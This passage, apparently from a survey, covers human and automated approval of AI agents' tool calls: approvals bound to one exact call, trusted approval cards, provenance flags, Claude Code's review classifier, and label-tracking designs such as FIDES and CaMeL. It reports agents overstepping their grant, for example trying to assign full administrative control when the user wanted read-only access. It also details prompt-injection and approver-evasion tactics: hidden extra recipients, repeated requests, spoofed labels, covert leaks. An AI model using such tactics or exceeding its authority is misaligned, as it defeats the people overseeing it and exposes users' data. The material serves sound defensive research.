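Trusted software therefore has to write the approval request from the actual tool call. If the developer's assistant wants to comment on issue 12 of `acme/website`, the software should take the repository, the issue number and the full text of the comment from the call it will run. The agent's explanation can appear too, as long as the screen marks it as unverified.

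### One approval for one call

An accurate request is not enough if the agent can use the approval for a different call. The approval must apply only to the call the approver saw, which security engineers call binding.

Online payments offer a precedent. Kodathala and colleagues explain that European rules from 2018 tie the code that authorises a remote payment to that payment's amount and payee. The payer must see both, and changing either one invalidates the code, so a code for a €20 payment to a bookshop can't authorise a €2,000 payment to somebody else.

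Common ways of approving an agent's actions often fall short of this standard:

| Form of approval | Weakness |
|---|---|
| "Yes" in the agent's chat | The agent writes the question, and anybody who can write in the chat can answer it |
| A phone prompt with the agent's own text | The person approves a description, which may not match the call |
| A one-time code | The code has no connection to a particular call |
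| Approval of a tool or session | The approval also covers calls the person never saw |

Kodathala and colleagues built a reference system called Agent Step-Up that meets both requirements. It runs on a separate machine that the agent can't control, and works as follows:

1. The agent sends a tool call, with an optional explanation. The system converts the call into a standard description that includes the tool, every argument, everyone and everything the call affects, and an expiry time.
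2. It calculates a digest of this description. A digest is a short fingerprint that changes if any detail changes.
3. If the owner's policy requires approval, the system shows a card on the user's phone, written from the description. The agent's explanation is in a separate box marked as untrusted.
4. If the user approves, the phone signs the digest together with a number that the system accepts only once.
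5. The system runs the call it stored in the first step, and marks the approval as used.

If *D* is the stored description and *D′* describes a call that the agent submits later, the system rejects the later call unless digest(*D′*) = digest(*D*). It would therefore reject a comment on issue 13 if the user had approved one on issue 12. For the comment, an invented card might look like this:

```
POST A PUBLIC COMMENT
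Where:   acme/website, issue 12
Text:    "Three issues are open. Two concern the login page..."
For:     the developer who started this run
Valid:   once, within ten minutes

Agent's explanation (not verified):
"Posting the summary you asked for."
```

The approval card has to list every recipient, show any text that would otherwise be invisible, and look different for any two calls that differ. Otherwise the person could misunderstand what they were signing even if the digest was correct.

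Existing standards cover parts of this problem. CIBA can send a request to a separate device, but as Kodathala and colleagues note, the software making the request supplies the details, and the resulting access token doesn't carry the user's signature on them. Two newer designs did better in their tests. Google's Agent Payments Protocol rejected attempts to disguise an amount or switch the payee, but two payments that each fit within a budget can still exceed it together unless the developer's software keeps a running total. Microsoft's action-bound approval design rejected calls that had changed after approval.

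The software kits that developers use to run agents are less consistent. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten of them, running nine and inspecting the code of the tenth. They could test binding in eight approval mechanisms. Three passed, one passed partly, and in the other four, something other than the approver could change the call after approval. They could test repeated requests in seven kits, and none limited them. By their reading, none of the ten produces an approval record that an outsider could verify. They didn't test proprietary coding agents such as Claude Code and Cursor. Developers can close several of these gaps with additional code.

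### How much does a trusted card help?

Kodathala and colleagues tested whether accurate requests lead to better decisions, using 15 language models from nine companies as approvers. Each model judged 23 attacks and 11 harmless requests that resembled them. They showed it each request in three forms: the agent's description alone, the trusted card with that description in its untrusted box, and the trusted card without the description. With repeated trials, this gave 6,120 decisions.

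| | Agent's description | Trusted card |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks refused | 30% | 98% |
| Range across the 15 models | 13–52% | 90–100% |
| Harmless requests refused | 0% | 16% |

In one attack, a user asked the agent to email a report to their boss, and the agent added another recipient without mentioning it. All 15 models approved the email when they were shown the agent's description, which matched the task. They all refused it when they were shown the card, because the card listed both recipients.

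Most refusals of harmless requests were caused by placeholder text, which Kodathala and colleagues had put in messages and files to avoid using real content. The card displayed this text, and in 88 of the 103 refusals the models' stated reason was that the agent was sending a placeholder instead of the report. Without those 88, the refusal rate for harmless requests would have been about 2%. The placeholders can't explain the improvement on attacks, because the models would still have caught at least 92% of attacks if every refusal that mentioned a placeholder were counted as a miss.

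Still, an approver who sees more details has more to object to, and real requests contain many details that are odd but harmless. The models did worst, at 88%, when an attack replaced a value with another plausible one. Even when the card accurately shows which account will receive a payment, the approver has to know which account is right.

The study didn't test any people. For the other experiments, Kodathala and colleagues wrote programs that imitate human approvers, with assumed chances of missing each kind of problem. They used 609 attacks from AgentDojo, the set of simulated tasks on which Progent was tested, and in each attack they had the agent falsely claim to be doing what the user wanted. When the agent wrote the request, 54% of attacks succeeded. With the trusted card, this fell to 3% for a simulated approver that always compared the card with the task.

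The card made no difference to a simulated approver that believed the agent's explanation, and 54% succeeded either way. Removing the explanation reduced this to 5%, but it made almost no difference to the language models, which apparently relied on the rest of the card. It is hard to know which result applies to people without studying them. The cautious choice is to hide the explanation until the user asks for it, as Agent Step-Up does by default.

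Binding an approval to a specific call is more dependable because it doesn't rely on the approver's attention. Simulated attacks that changed the call after approval always succeeded when the approval covered a whole session, and always failed when it was bound to the call. Kodathala and colleagues also used a program called Tamarin to prove that Agent Step-Up runs a call only if the user approved it. The proof assumes that the user decides from the trusted part of the card, that only the user can register the phone, and that the page displays the right card. When they removed any one of these assumptions, Tamarin found an attack.

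The separate phone didn't measurably improve on a trusted card shown on the agent's own machine, except where the two versions differed in whether they offered the user an "allow similar" option. But none of the attacks took control of that machine's screen, which is when a phone should help.

### Where approval still fails

An agent can ask again after a refusal. Agent Step-Up limits this by allowing one pending request per session and locking the agent out after three refusals. Even so, repeated requests succeeded in 45–60% of trials with a simulated human approver, compared with 100% without the limits.

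Limits on repeated requests help only so much, because even a few attempts can make a wrong approval likely. If an approver wrongly accepts 20% of bad requests and each decision is independent, the chance of accepting at least one of three is 49%. A tired or irritated approver may well do worse.

Whether broader approvals improve security can also depend on how attentive the approver is. In Agent Step-Up, a user can tick "allow similar" to approve a limited set of later calls, much like a lease. When attacks tried to extend an earlier approval to a new recipient, this option reduced their success rate from 20% to 0% with a fairly attentive simulated approver, because the system itself enforced the limits. With a careless one, it raised the rate from 30% to 70%, because one bad decision also covered the later calls.

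Kodathala and colleagues also simulated approvers who became more likely to approve with every prompt. When approvers were asked about every action, 35% of attacks succeeded, compared with 62% when they were asked about none. Asking only about amounts and new payees lowered the rate to 31%, but most of the successful attacks then used actions that no longer needed approval. The ranking of these three policies changed with the assumed rate of fatigue, so the results don't establish the best number of prompts. They illustrate that removing a prompt helps only if the action was safe to allow without asking.

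### Automated reviewers

An automated reviewer doesn't tire of routine prompts, and some products now use one in place of the user. In August 2026, Anthropic made automated review the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar mode called Auto-review.

According to Anthropic, Claude Code allows some actions without review, such as reading files and editing those in the current project. Shell commands, web requests and most other actions go to a classifier, a language model that decides whether to block them. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results that tools returned.

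Anthropic's classifier for approving an agent's actions doesn't see the agent's explanations or tool results. This is meant to prevent a misleading text from persuading both the agent and its approver. The agent can't sway the classifier with a persuasive excuse, and the classifier doesn't read the text in which an attacker would plant instructions. When Anthropic included the explanations and tool results, the classifier was worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's request. A version that saw only tool calls missed the fewest of these actions, but it blocked things the user had plainly asked for.

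The classifier works in two stages. A quick filter blocks anything doubtful, and then the same model reconsiders the blocked actions with more careful reasoning. Anthropic published error rates for both:

| | Quick filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, out of 10,000 from employees' real work | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overeager actions missed, out of 52 | 6.6% | 17% |
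| Synthetic attempts to leak data missed, out of 1,000 | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage prevents many unnecessary interruptions but lets more dangerous actions through. The 17% figure is based on only 52 real cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" hasn't necessarily agreed to overwriting the history of a shared project.

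In later work, Anthropic gave the classifier more facts about the agent's surroundings, such as whether a repository is public and whether it contains unsaved work. Like the trusted card, these facts don't depend on the agent's own description. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for safety, attacked the classifier before and after these changes. The share of attacks the classifier missed fell from 12% to 7%.

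In the test where 13.6% of people refused a dangerous command, the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. It blocked 800 that a person had approved, while people refused only six that it allowed. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automated review. Users chose their own mode, so differences in their work could explain some of the gap.

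Yan's results are less favourable to automated review. People who approved each action appear to have blocked about six percentage points more of the excessive actions than the model did, although this difference is probably too small to mean much. Those participants had little to do except supervise, whereas Anthropic's testers were trying to finish coding work. An automated reviewer may therefore be much better than a distracted user but no better than a careful one. Anthropic acknowledges that users who carefully check every action might be less protected if they switched to automated review.

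Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test coding agents against planted instructions in 72 scenarios, ten times each. No attack succeeded against three Claude models with automated review, but those models almost never followed the attacks without it either, so we can learn little about the reviewer from this result. In Codex, attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review. This suggests the review helped, although a competitor commissioned the test and OpenAI has since released a new version.

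Claude Code's reviewer, a classifier, can also catch an agent requesting too much authority. In one of Anthropic's internal incidents, a user wanted read-only access to billing data, and the agent tried to assign a role with full administrative control. The classifier blocked the assignment because the role gave more access than the user wanted.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can try a safer approach. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. If the agent is running unattended, the session ends instead. The classifier cannot approve some actions at all, such as sending secrets to an outside service. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

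The system involves a person after a certain number of blocks, regardless of how uncertain the classifier is, so a dangerous action that it wrongly classifies as authorised will go ahead without anyone seeing it. The person who takes over after repeated blocks gets the cases in which the agent has been most persistent, and may not have been paying attention for hours. Anthropic doesn't report how well people judge these cases. Michael and Roesner add that automated reviewers in commercial agents give users little transparency or control, which makes it harder for users to learn which actions still need their attention.

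Hiding tool results also prevents the classifier from tracing where a value came from. Suppose the agent tries to cancel a job on a shared computer, and the user never gave the job's number. The classifier can't tell whether the agent found the number through a proper search or made it up. Anthropic accepts this limitation because hiding tool results keeps attackers' text away from the classifier.

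## Why tell approvers that a request came from untrusted content?

Approvers need to know where a request came from because the same request can be proper when the user prompted it and suspect when a web page did, and the action alone doesn't show which. An accurate approval card shows what the agent will do. A provenance flag, a notice that untrusted content may have influenced the request, helps the approver judge why. The closest experiments test only related questions, so the case for flags is based mainly on argument and arithmetic.

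### Two prompts for the same access

Suppose the developer asks the coding assistant to summarise the open issues in `acme/website`. Partway through, the assistant asks to read a private repository. Trusted software writes this card from the actual request:

```
READ A PRIVATE REPOSITORY
Where:   acme/billing, all files
For:     the developer who started this run
Valid:   20 minutes
```

This may be exactly what the developer wants. They may have added "and check whether the login bug comes from our billing code", in which case the assistant can't finish without the access. Or a stranger may have written in issue 15 that AI assistants should read every file in `acme/billing` first. The card would look the same either way. In the second case, a card with a provenance flag could continue:

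```
ORIGIN: untrusted content may have influenced this request
Source:      acme/website, issue 15, third comment
Written by:  "dana-k", no role at acme
             (anyone with a GitHub account can comment)
Influenced:  the choice of repository, which does not
             appear in your instructions
```

If an agent requests access to billing, a developer who started the job a minute ago may remember that they never mentioned it. Flagging that the request came from untrusted content matters more when the job has been running for an hour, when a colleague has to approve the request, or when the original instruction was vague, such as "fix the build".

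Telling approvers where a request came from could also help them catch attacks that replace one plausible value with another, which model approvers missed most often in tests by Kodathala and colleagues. If the approval request for a payment shows that the account number came from an email that arrived this morning and not from the company's supplier records, the approver has a specific reason to check it.

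### What a useful flag names

"Untrusted content present" is too vague to act on. A useful flag names the source, who could have written it, and what it influenced.

The request should identify the source precisely enough for the approver to open it, so "issue 15, third comment" is better than "GitHub". The text's possible authors matter more than its apparent author, because a shared document may have fifty editors. The whole idea for the action may come from the untrusted text, or only one detail, such as the recipient of an email.

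*The Verifiable Action Card* (Irshad, Mughees and colleagues, 2026) builds this last distinction into an approval screen for agents that operate a web browser. The card takes the recipient, amount and other details from the action the browser is about to perform, and the system records whether they came from the user's instruction or from the page. The card appears in the browser's own interface, where the page can't alter it. In a benchmark of 24 scenarios, attacks succeeded 68% to 100% of the time without the card, depending on the model, and never with it. The agents completed 78% of the legitimate tasks. But the card combines five protections, and a program, rather than a person, acted as the approver, so the result doesn't show whether people would pay attention to the origin of a request.

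Trusted software has to write the flag as well as the rest of the card. An agent under an attacker's influence can always claim that the user made the request. The card designed by Kodathala and colleagues has a line for the request's origin, but the agent fills it in. In the attack where the agent secretly added a second recipient to an email, the line listed the user's own message as the origin, with a warning that nobody had verified this.

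Outsiders may also try to write parts of the flag. One attack in the same study gives an argument a name such as "Verified by client", so that it looks like one of the card's own labels. Someone commenting on an issue could choose the display name "acme security team". The card should identify sources by details an outsider can't choose, such as the issue number, and put any text from outside in quotation marks.

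A flag could also help automated reviewers that don't receive tool results, such as Anthropic's classifier. Software could give the classifier the source of a value without including any of the attacker's text.

### How much does a flag change the odds?

The value of a flag depends on how often it appears on legitimate requests. Take some invented numbers. Suppose 0.5% of requests are malicious, and the flag appears on 90% of those and 10% of legitimate ones. For 10,000 requests, this gives:

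| | Malicious | Legitimate | Chance that a request in this row is malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 45 | 995 | 4.3% |
| Not flagged | 5 | 8,955 | 0.06% |

In general, if *q* is the share of requests that are malicious, *s* the share of malicious requests with a flag and *f* the share of legitimate requests with one, then:

P(malicious, given a flag) = *sq* / (*sq* + *f*(1 − *q*))

The flag raises the chance that a request is malicious from 0.5% to 4.3%, so an approver with limited attention would do well to focus mostly on the 1,040 flagged requests.

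Now suppose the agent spends all day reading strangers' messages, and the flag appears on 80% of its legitimate requests. The approver sees 8,005 flagged requests, of which 45 are malicious. The chance that a flagged request is malicious falls to about 0.56%, barely above the 0.5% rate among all requests. Flagging every malicious request would raise this only to 0.62%. The ratio *s*/*f* determines how informative the flag is, and it has fallen from 9 to about 1.1. When a flag is this common, reducing false alarms helps far more than flagging the last few malicious requests.

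Even in the favourable case, about 22 of every 23 flagged requests are legitimate. An approver who treats the flag as proof that a request is illegitimate will usually be wrong, and will probably learn to ignore it. The flag works better as a pointer to something the approver can check. If it names the third comment on issue 15, for example, the approver can check that comment in a few seconds.

An owner can estimate *f* before relying on flags. Microsoft's FIDES, an experimental feature of its Agent Framework, labels an agent's input as trusted or untrusted and checks those labels before a sensitive tool runs. Its trial mode blocks nothing, and Microsoft's documentation suggests using the log to see what it would have blocked. Learning *q* and *s* is much harder, because attacks are rare and successful ones may go unnoticed.

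### Do people decide better with more background?

Hossain and colleagues tested whether people make better decisions when an approval screen shows how a request came about. In their main example, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only the summary totals to an outside auditor. Instructions planted in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into `report.csv`. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The user has allowed the tool and approved the recipient, and the file name looks ordinary, so the request looks fine to anyone who doesn't know what went into the file.

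Eighty unpaid volunteers each made 12 decisions, half of them about requests that broke the user's rules. The researchers assigned 20 people to each of four interfaces. One of these, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, contains the same facts as the chronological log but arranges them around the action's consequence. It quotes the user's restriction, shows the exact action, and explains in a sentence or two how they are connected, for example that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. The approver can open the events behind that explanation, which are recorded by software that tracks the agent's files.

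| Interface | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The same, with the exact details of the call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Call details, the user's restriction and a chronological log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| Cumulative Consent Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

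Most of the improvement came from giving people the information at all. Whether the ledger works better than the log is uncertain. After adjusting for differences between tasks and people, Hossain and colleagues estimate that the ledger reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. For violations that depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each interface.

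People also refused more legitimate requests as the interfaces became more detailed, which would matter more in ordinary use, where attacks are rarer. If the same rates held when only 5 requests in 1,000 were malicious, people shown the ledger would refuse about 1.5 more malicious requests than people shown the short description, and about 58 more legitimate ones. The rates probably wouldn't hold, because people who almost never see an attack are likely to become less suspicious of every request.

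None of the four conditions tests a provenance flag on its own. The chronological log added the user's restriction and the agent's history together, so either could explain the improvement. In the invoice example, the ledger's statement traces the attachment's contents but not who prompted the agent to include them. Irshad and colleagues tested their card without its provenance component in a preliminary study of one model, but the approver was simulated, so the study can't show how people respond. A direct test would give two groups of people cards that were identical except that only one group's included the origin lines, and would vary how often the flag appeared on legitimate requests.

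The study is still reasonable evidence that facts from outside a request can improve decisions about it. We can only infer that the request's origin is one of those facts, but the inference is plausible, because an approver who knew that a vendor's note had led to the file would have had a good reason to open it.

### Can the agent weigh its sources itself?

If models reliably discounted statements from sources with no authority, the agent could deal with provenance itself, and approvers would have less need to be told that a request came from untrusted content. Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection*, tested whether models do this on 450 tasks in which a model had to choose the next tool call and fill in its details. The prompt included a policy on which sources could determine the decision. The researchers added one statement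 to each task and changed only its label, which was either trusted and current or untrusted and external.

Changing the label changed the model's action in 5.4% of cases when the statement contradicted the right answer, and in 1.7% when it supported the right answer. The errors show how far the models discounted an untrusted source:

| Statement added to the task | Wrong actions, across five models |
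|---|---|
| None | 6.7% |
| Contradicts the right answer, labelled untrusted | 9.5% |
| Contradicts the right answer, labelled trusted | 12.2% |

The untrusted label therefore removed only about half of the extra errors that the contradictory statement caused. It removed most of them for Llama-3.3-70B but made almost no difference for Qwen3-30B (6.0% against 6.3%).

Including the policy in the prompt reduced the models' error rate from 14.9% to 9.5% in cases with an untrusted contradictory statement. Most of this gain came from one Mistral model, whose rate fell from 20.8% to 2.7%, while DeepSeek-V2-Lite did slightly worse with the policy. The policy also reduced errors when the contradictory statement was labelled trusted, so it seems to have made the models more accurate in general as well as more careful about sources.

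A correct action can also hide a model's dependence on a bad source. In one task, the user authorised two bags for a flight, but an old preference was for four. Qwen3-4B chose two. It chose four when the researchers removed the user's authorisation, and two again when they also removed the old preference. This pattern occurred in 2.4% of comparisons. An agent might therefore pass a test when it has the right information, then follow a stranger's note when a lookup fails.

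Liao and colleagues designed these tasks to provoke mistakes, so the percentages don't estimate how often agents err in practice. They tested small and medium-sized models that anyone can download, and larger commercial models may do better. The task was probably easier than the real one, because the labels were plain text in the prompt, whereas a working agent would have to keep track of where each tool result came from. The results are still a good reason not to leave the judgement entirely to the agent.

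A model given a provenance flag may not use it well, which matters when the approver is itself a model. In an experiment reported in *Agent-to-Agent Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web*, Boots (2026) had an agent prepare briefs with help from other agents, one of which tried to get it to do something the user hadn't authorised, such as publishing a draft. The agent always knew the verified identity of whoever sent it a message. Under attack, it requested an unauthorised action in 47.5% of cases, rising to 76.25% when it could also see which sources each report was derived from.

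A third version added independent checks of the evidence and instructions to check what the user had permitted. The rate fell to 15%, and the agent still completed every legitimate task. Boots tested only one small model, Qwen3-4B, and doesn't establish why the extra information backfired. A visible list of sources may have made the reports look better supported. A request's source doesn't establish whether the user allowed it, so a flag for an automated reviewer should probably appear next to the user's actual instructions and permissions, with a rule for what to do when they conflict.

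### Objections to flags

People often want agents to follow instructions in documents. A developer who says "set up this project by following its README" expects the agent to run commands the developer hasn't read. A warning that each command came from the README would be accurate but nearly useless. The card could instead record that the user named this document, and keep the stronger warning for text the agent found on its own.

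However, naming a document doesn't mean approving everything in it. The README can reasonably determine which packages to install, but not whether to send the developer's passwords to a server. Liao and colleagues make the same distinction in their audit, where a source may have authority over which tool the agent uses but not over one of the values it enters. Some cases will stay unclear, such as how much authority a user gives to the people who wrote the open issues by saying "deal with the open issues".

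Frequent flags are a more serious problem, because people already stop reading repeated prompts. In FIDES, once an untrusted issue enters the model's input, the rest of the run counts as untrusted unless the developer explicitly removes the issue. For an agent that summarises issues, this covers nearly everything it does. The flag would appear on legitimate and malicious requests alike, so *s*/*f* would be close to 1 and the approver would learn almost nothing from it. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), the paper on which FIDES is based, acknowledges that labelling a model's response according to everything the model has read "may be overly conservative". Flagging only the requests that untrusted text appears to have influenced would be more informative, but it would also miss more attacks, because it is harder to establish that a text influenced a request than that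 the agent read it.

The absence of a flag can mislead too. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an approver without flags refuses 40% of malicious requests. With flags, they look closely at flagged requests and barely glance at the rest, so they refuse 80% of malicious requests that have a flag and 10% of those that don't. The share they refuse overall depends on *s*, the share of malicious requests with a flag:

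| Malicious requests with a flag | Malicious requests refused |
|---|---|
| No flags in use | 40% |
| 90% | 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 10% = 73% |
| 30% | 0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 10% = 31% |

In this example, flags do more harm than good if they appear on fewer than about 43% of malicious requests. If attackers learn to avoid the flag, they benefit from the approver's trust in it, so a flag that worked well against old attacks could become harmful.

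Some harmful requests also arise without untrusted content. The assistant that tried to change a dashboard's permissions was responding to a deadline its own user had mentioned. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) describes a user who asks an agent to debug an application and email a report to a teammate. The agent includes sensitive data in the report. Every step fits the request, and this can happen without an outsider interfering.

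An approval card should never present a missing flag as a sign of safety. "No untrusted source recorded" is more accurate than a green tick, and a request with an incomplete history should have a separate notice. The monitor behind the Cumulative Consent Ledger similarly reports missing evidence as "unknown" instead of treating the action as allowed.

### Flag, ask or block?

When a request may have come from untrusted content, FIDES can either block the action or ask a person to approve it. Microsoft's documentation suggests blocking for production systems in low-trust environments, and asking for interactive use, development and testing. If the developer chooses approval, the prompt names the blocked tool and the label that caused the block, and the user can still allow the call. This comes close to an official recommendation of provenance flags, although the prompt names a label such as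 "untrusted", not the issue or its author. Microsoft describes these approvals as coarse and says it may add a fuller explanation of why the user has to decide.

Other companies' guidance supports the reasoning behind flags. OpenAI advises businesses to "prevent untrusted context from independently authorizing consequential actions". A system can do this by blocking the action or requiring someone else's approval. AWS, Amazon's cloud service, recommends sending riskier requests to a person and judging risk partly from signals such as how often requests arrive and where they come from. It warns against having a language model judge the risk if it has read the untrusted content behind the request, because that content could influence it. The content could also influence a model that decides whether to show a flag.

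Blocking doesn't depend on anybody's attention, but it stops legitimate work. In the first invented example, blocking every flagged request would stop 45 malicious requests and 995 legitimate ones, or about 22 legitimate for each malicious one. That is worthwhile if the average malicious request would do more than 22 times as much harm as refusing a legitimate one. Publishing private code probably would do that much harm, and adding a label to an issue almost certainly wouldn't. When the flag appears on 80% of legitimate requests, a malicious request has to do about 177 times as much harm for blocking to be worthwhile.

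Asking a person disrupts each legitimate request less than blocking it would, but it stops only the attacks that the person catches. An approver who refuses half of the flagged malicious requests would let 22 or 23 of the 45 through. This is a strong argument for blocking actions that can't be undone, unless the user asked for them directly.

A flag can also determine which requests a person sees. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) describes a simulation of an agent whose model an attacker fully controlled. Software outside the model restricted the agent to what its task required, but in 23.1% of runs the attacker still carried out an unauthorised action, such as writing a false report to a permitted file. The researchers rated each action's harm from 0 to 10, and the average was 0.69.

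Asking a simulated reviewer about the most severe actions made no difference, because the software already blocked them. When the researchers had the system also ask about milder actions once the agent had read untrusted content, the attacker's success rate fell to 8.7% and the average harm to 0.26. The agent needed about 0.57 approvals per ordinary task and completed slightly fewer of these tasks.

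These figures depend on the assumption that the reviewer starts by catching 90% of bad requests and does worse when requests are frequent or repeated. The simulation also assumes that the flag only brings a request to the reviewer and doesn't help them judge it, so a flag that also named the request's source might do better. Even then, the flag couldn't replace the other controls. When Aljumaily and colleagues removed the software restrictions and relied on the reviewer alone, an attacker who kept asking obtained a severe action in every run.

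## How can a system tell where a request came from?

A system can tell where a request came from only if software outside the model records what the agent reads and tracks it into what the agent writes. This record can reliably show that untrusted content could have influenced a request. Showing that it did is much harder, because a language model computes each output from all its input at once. Recent designs address this problem by either keeping untrusted text away from the part of the agent that chooses actions or estimating which text influenced the request.

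### Why the agent can't report the origin itself

An agent's answer about where a request came from is no more reliable than the rest of what it says about the request, because the text that steered the agent can also shape its answer. Even an honest agent can be wrong about why it acted, since it keeps no separate record of which input led to which action.

The Cumulative Consent Ledger, an approval screen that Hossain and colleagues tested on volunteers, uses a monitor that records the calls the agent actually makes, with their arguments and effects, and ignores the agent's own account. *PROVISO* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same caution to the agent's reasoning by treating everything the agent writes after reading outside text as if it also came from outside.

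### Following labels through the invoice example

Label tracking, also called taint tracking or information-flow control, has three steps:

1. When a tool returns data, software labels the data with its source, the people who could have written it and the people who may read it.
2. When the agent makes something new from several inputs, the software combines their labels.
3. Before a tool call runs, the software checks the labels on the call and its arguments against a policy.

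If *z* comes from *x* and *y*, the labels combine like this:

- writers(*z*) = writers(*x*) ∪ writers(*y*)
- readers(*z*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*)

When a system combines two inputs, anyone who could have written either one could have influenced the result, but only people allowed to read both are allowed to read the result. Many systems use a simpler label that marks the result as untrusted if any input is untrusted.

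In the invoice example from Hossain and colleagues, a vendor's note led the agent to put raw invoice rows into `report.csv`, although the user wanted the auditor to get only the totals. With some invented labels, the record would be:

| | Who could have written it | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| The user's instruction | User | Finance team, auditor |
| Raw invoice rows | Finance team | Finance team |
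| Vendor's note | Vendor | Finance team, vendor |
| `report.csv` | User, finance team, vendor | Finance team |

When an agent writes a file, the ledger's monitor gives the file the labels of everything the agent has read so far. The agent may not have copied from every source, but applying all the labels prevents a sensitive source from being left out of the record unnoticed.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, the paper behind Microsoft's FIDES, gives two basic policies for the third step. An agent may take a consequential action only if nothing untrusted influenced the call, and it may send data only to people who are allowed to read it. The request to send `report.csv` breaks both policies, because the agent had read the vendor's note and the auditor isn't allowed to read the raw rows. The software can now show the approver both facts without asking the agent.

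But a file containing only the totals would have the same labels, because the agent would have computed the totals from the raw rows, possibly after reading the vendor's note. Labels show which sources went into a file, but not whether the agent copied them, added them up or ignored them. The ledger's monitor also records each operation, and compares how the agent made the file with the user's restriction to "summary totals only". A system with labels alone would need a rule, or a person, to decide when a total is safe to send.

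### One untrusted page taints everything afterwards

Label tracking is fairly precise in ordinary programs. If a spreadsheet cell adds up two other cells, its value depends only on those two. A language model has no comparable structure that the software can follow. Once the agent has read a stranger's issue, any later word or tool call might depend on it, so the cautious choice is to label all of them untrusted, including calls the agent would have made anyway.

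Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, measured how often agents needed approval on AgentDojo's simulated tasks. With OpenAI's o3-mini model, an agent that asked permission for every consequential action needed an average of 48.2 approvals across all the tasks it completed. An agent that asked only when the labels broke a policy needed 32.4.

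The labels triggered approval requests for roughly two-thirds of the consequential actions, and every one was a false alarm because these runs contained no attacks. Suppose, as in the earlier invented example, that 0.5% of requests are malicious, and that the labels flag all the malicious ones. A flagged request would then have about a 0.7% chance of being malicious, so the approver would have almost no reason to check it more carefully than any other request.

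One approach is to restrict an agent only when it has handled both untrusted content and sensitive data. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes FORGE, which lets an agent read any file but traces how each piece of data depends on earlier ones. It blocks an email only if both kinds of data have reached the agent's context. No attack succeeded in five trials, which is too few to establish much about the success rate. The rule would not block emails from an agent that reads strangers' issues but never opens anything private. It also allows some harmful actions, such as posting an attacker's text in public.

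### CaMeL: plan first, read later

If the model that chooses the actions never reads untrusted text, that text can't influence its choices. CaMeL, proposed by Debenedetti and colleagues in 2025, applies this idea using two models. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) describes how it works. A privileged model turns the user's request into a plan written in a restricted form of Python. A quarantined model reads the untrusted content and returns its answers in a fixed format. Every value carries a label recording where it came from and who may have it, and the software checks each tool call against a policy.

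For a request to email the team lead a summary of open issues, the plan might look like this:

```
issues  = list_issues("acme/website", state="open")
summary = quarantined_model("Summarise these", issues)
send_email(to=team_lead, body=summary)
```

The privileged model writes all three lines before any of the issues have been read. A planted instruction in issue 15 can corrupt the summary, but it can't add a fourth line or change the recipient. The labels are also much more useful to an approver. An approval card could show that the recipient came from the user and the text came from the issues, whereas simple label tracking would mark the whole email as untrusted.

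Because the plan is code, developers can also analyse it with ordinary program analysis tools. Christodorescu and colleagues note that this assumes the agent's tools have clear meanings, such as "send email". An analyst could learn very little from a plan made of clicks and keystrokes.

The main drawback is reduced flexibility. As Kolluri and colleagues point out, a CaMeL plan can't depend on what the tools return, so CaMeL can't carry out a request like "Do whatever issue 12 asks", where the steps are in the issue. Tallam and Miller say CaMeL completed 67% of AgentDojo's tasks, and that by default it rejects any call with untrusted data in its arguments, which would include the email above. They work for a security company and are describing somebody else's system, which is a reason for some caution about the figure. They also say that using two models roughly doubles the number of model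 calls.

CaMeL can also leak information without sending it directly. In one of Tallam and Miller's examples, a loop contacts a server once for each unit of a secret number, so anyone who can read the server's log can learn the number by counting the visits. CaMeL also doesn't inspect the final answer, so if a summary repeats an attacker's instruction to forward a file, the user might follow it.

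### FIDES: hide the text until the agent needs it

FIDES lets the agent adjust its plan as it works. After each tool call, the software compares the label of every returned field with the label of the agent's context, meaning everything the planning model has read so far. If a field would make the context less trusted, the software stores the field in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model then has three options:

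- It can pass the variable to another tool without reading it.
- It can have a quarantined model, which has no tools, answer a question about the variable. The answer goes into a new variable.
- It can open the variable, after which the whole context takes on the variable's label.

FIDES labels each argument separately. When the agent sends a message, a policy can require a trusted recipient but allow the text to come from a web search. A provenance flag could then identify which argument came from outside.

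Sometimes the agent needs only a small fact about the hidden text. Suppose the user asks it to check three emails for a meeting request and create an event if it finds one. The quarantined model can answer yes or no, and the agent can read that answer. A choice among *k* options carries at most log₂ *k* bits, so a yes or no carries at most one, which is too little to contain an instruction. A policy can accept one untrusted bit where it would reject free text.

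This stops an email's author from giving the agent new orders, but the author can still lie to get a "yes". If the agent takes the event's details from the email, the author may also be able to choose the guests.

#### What FIDES guarantees and costs

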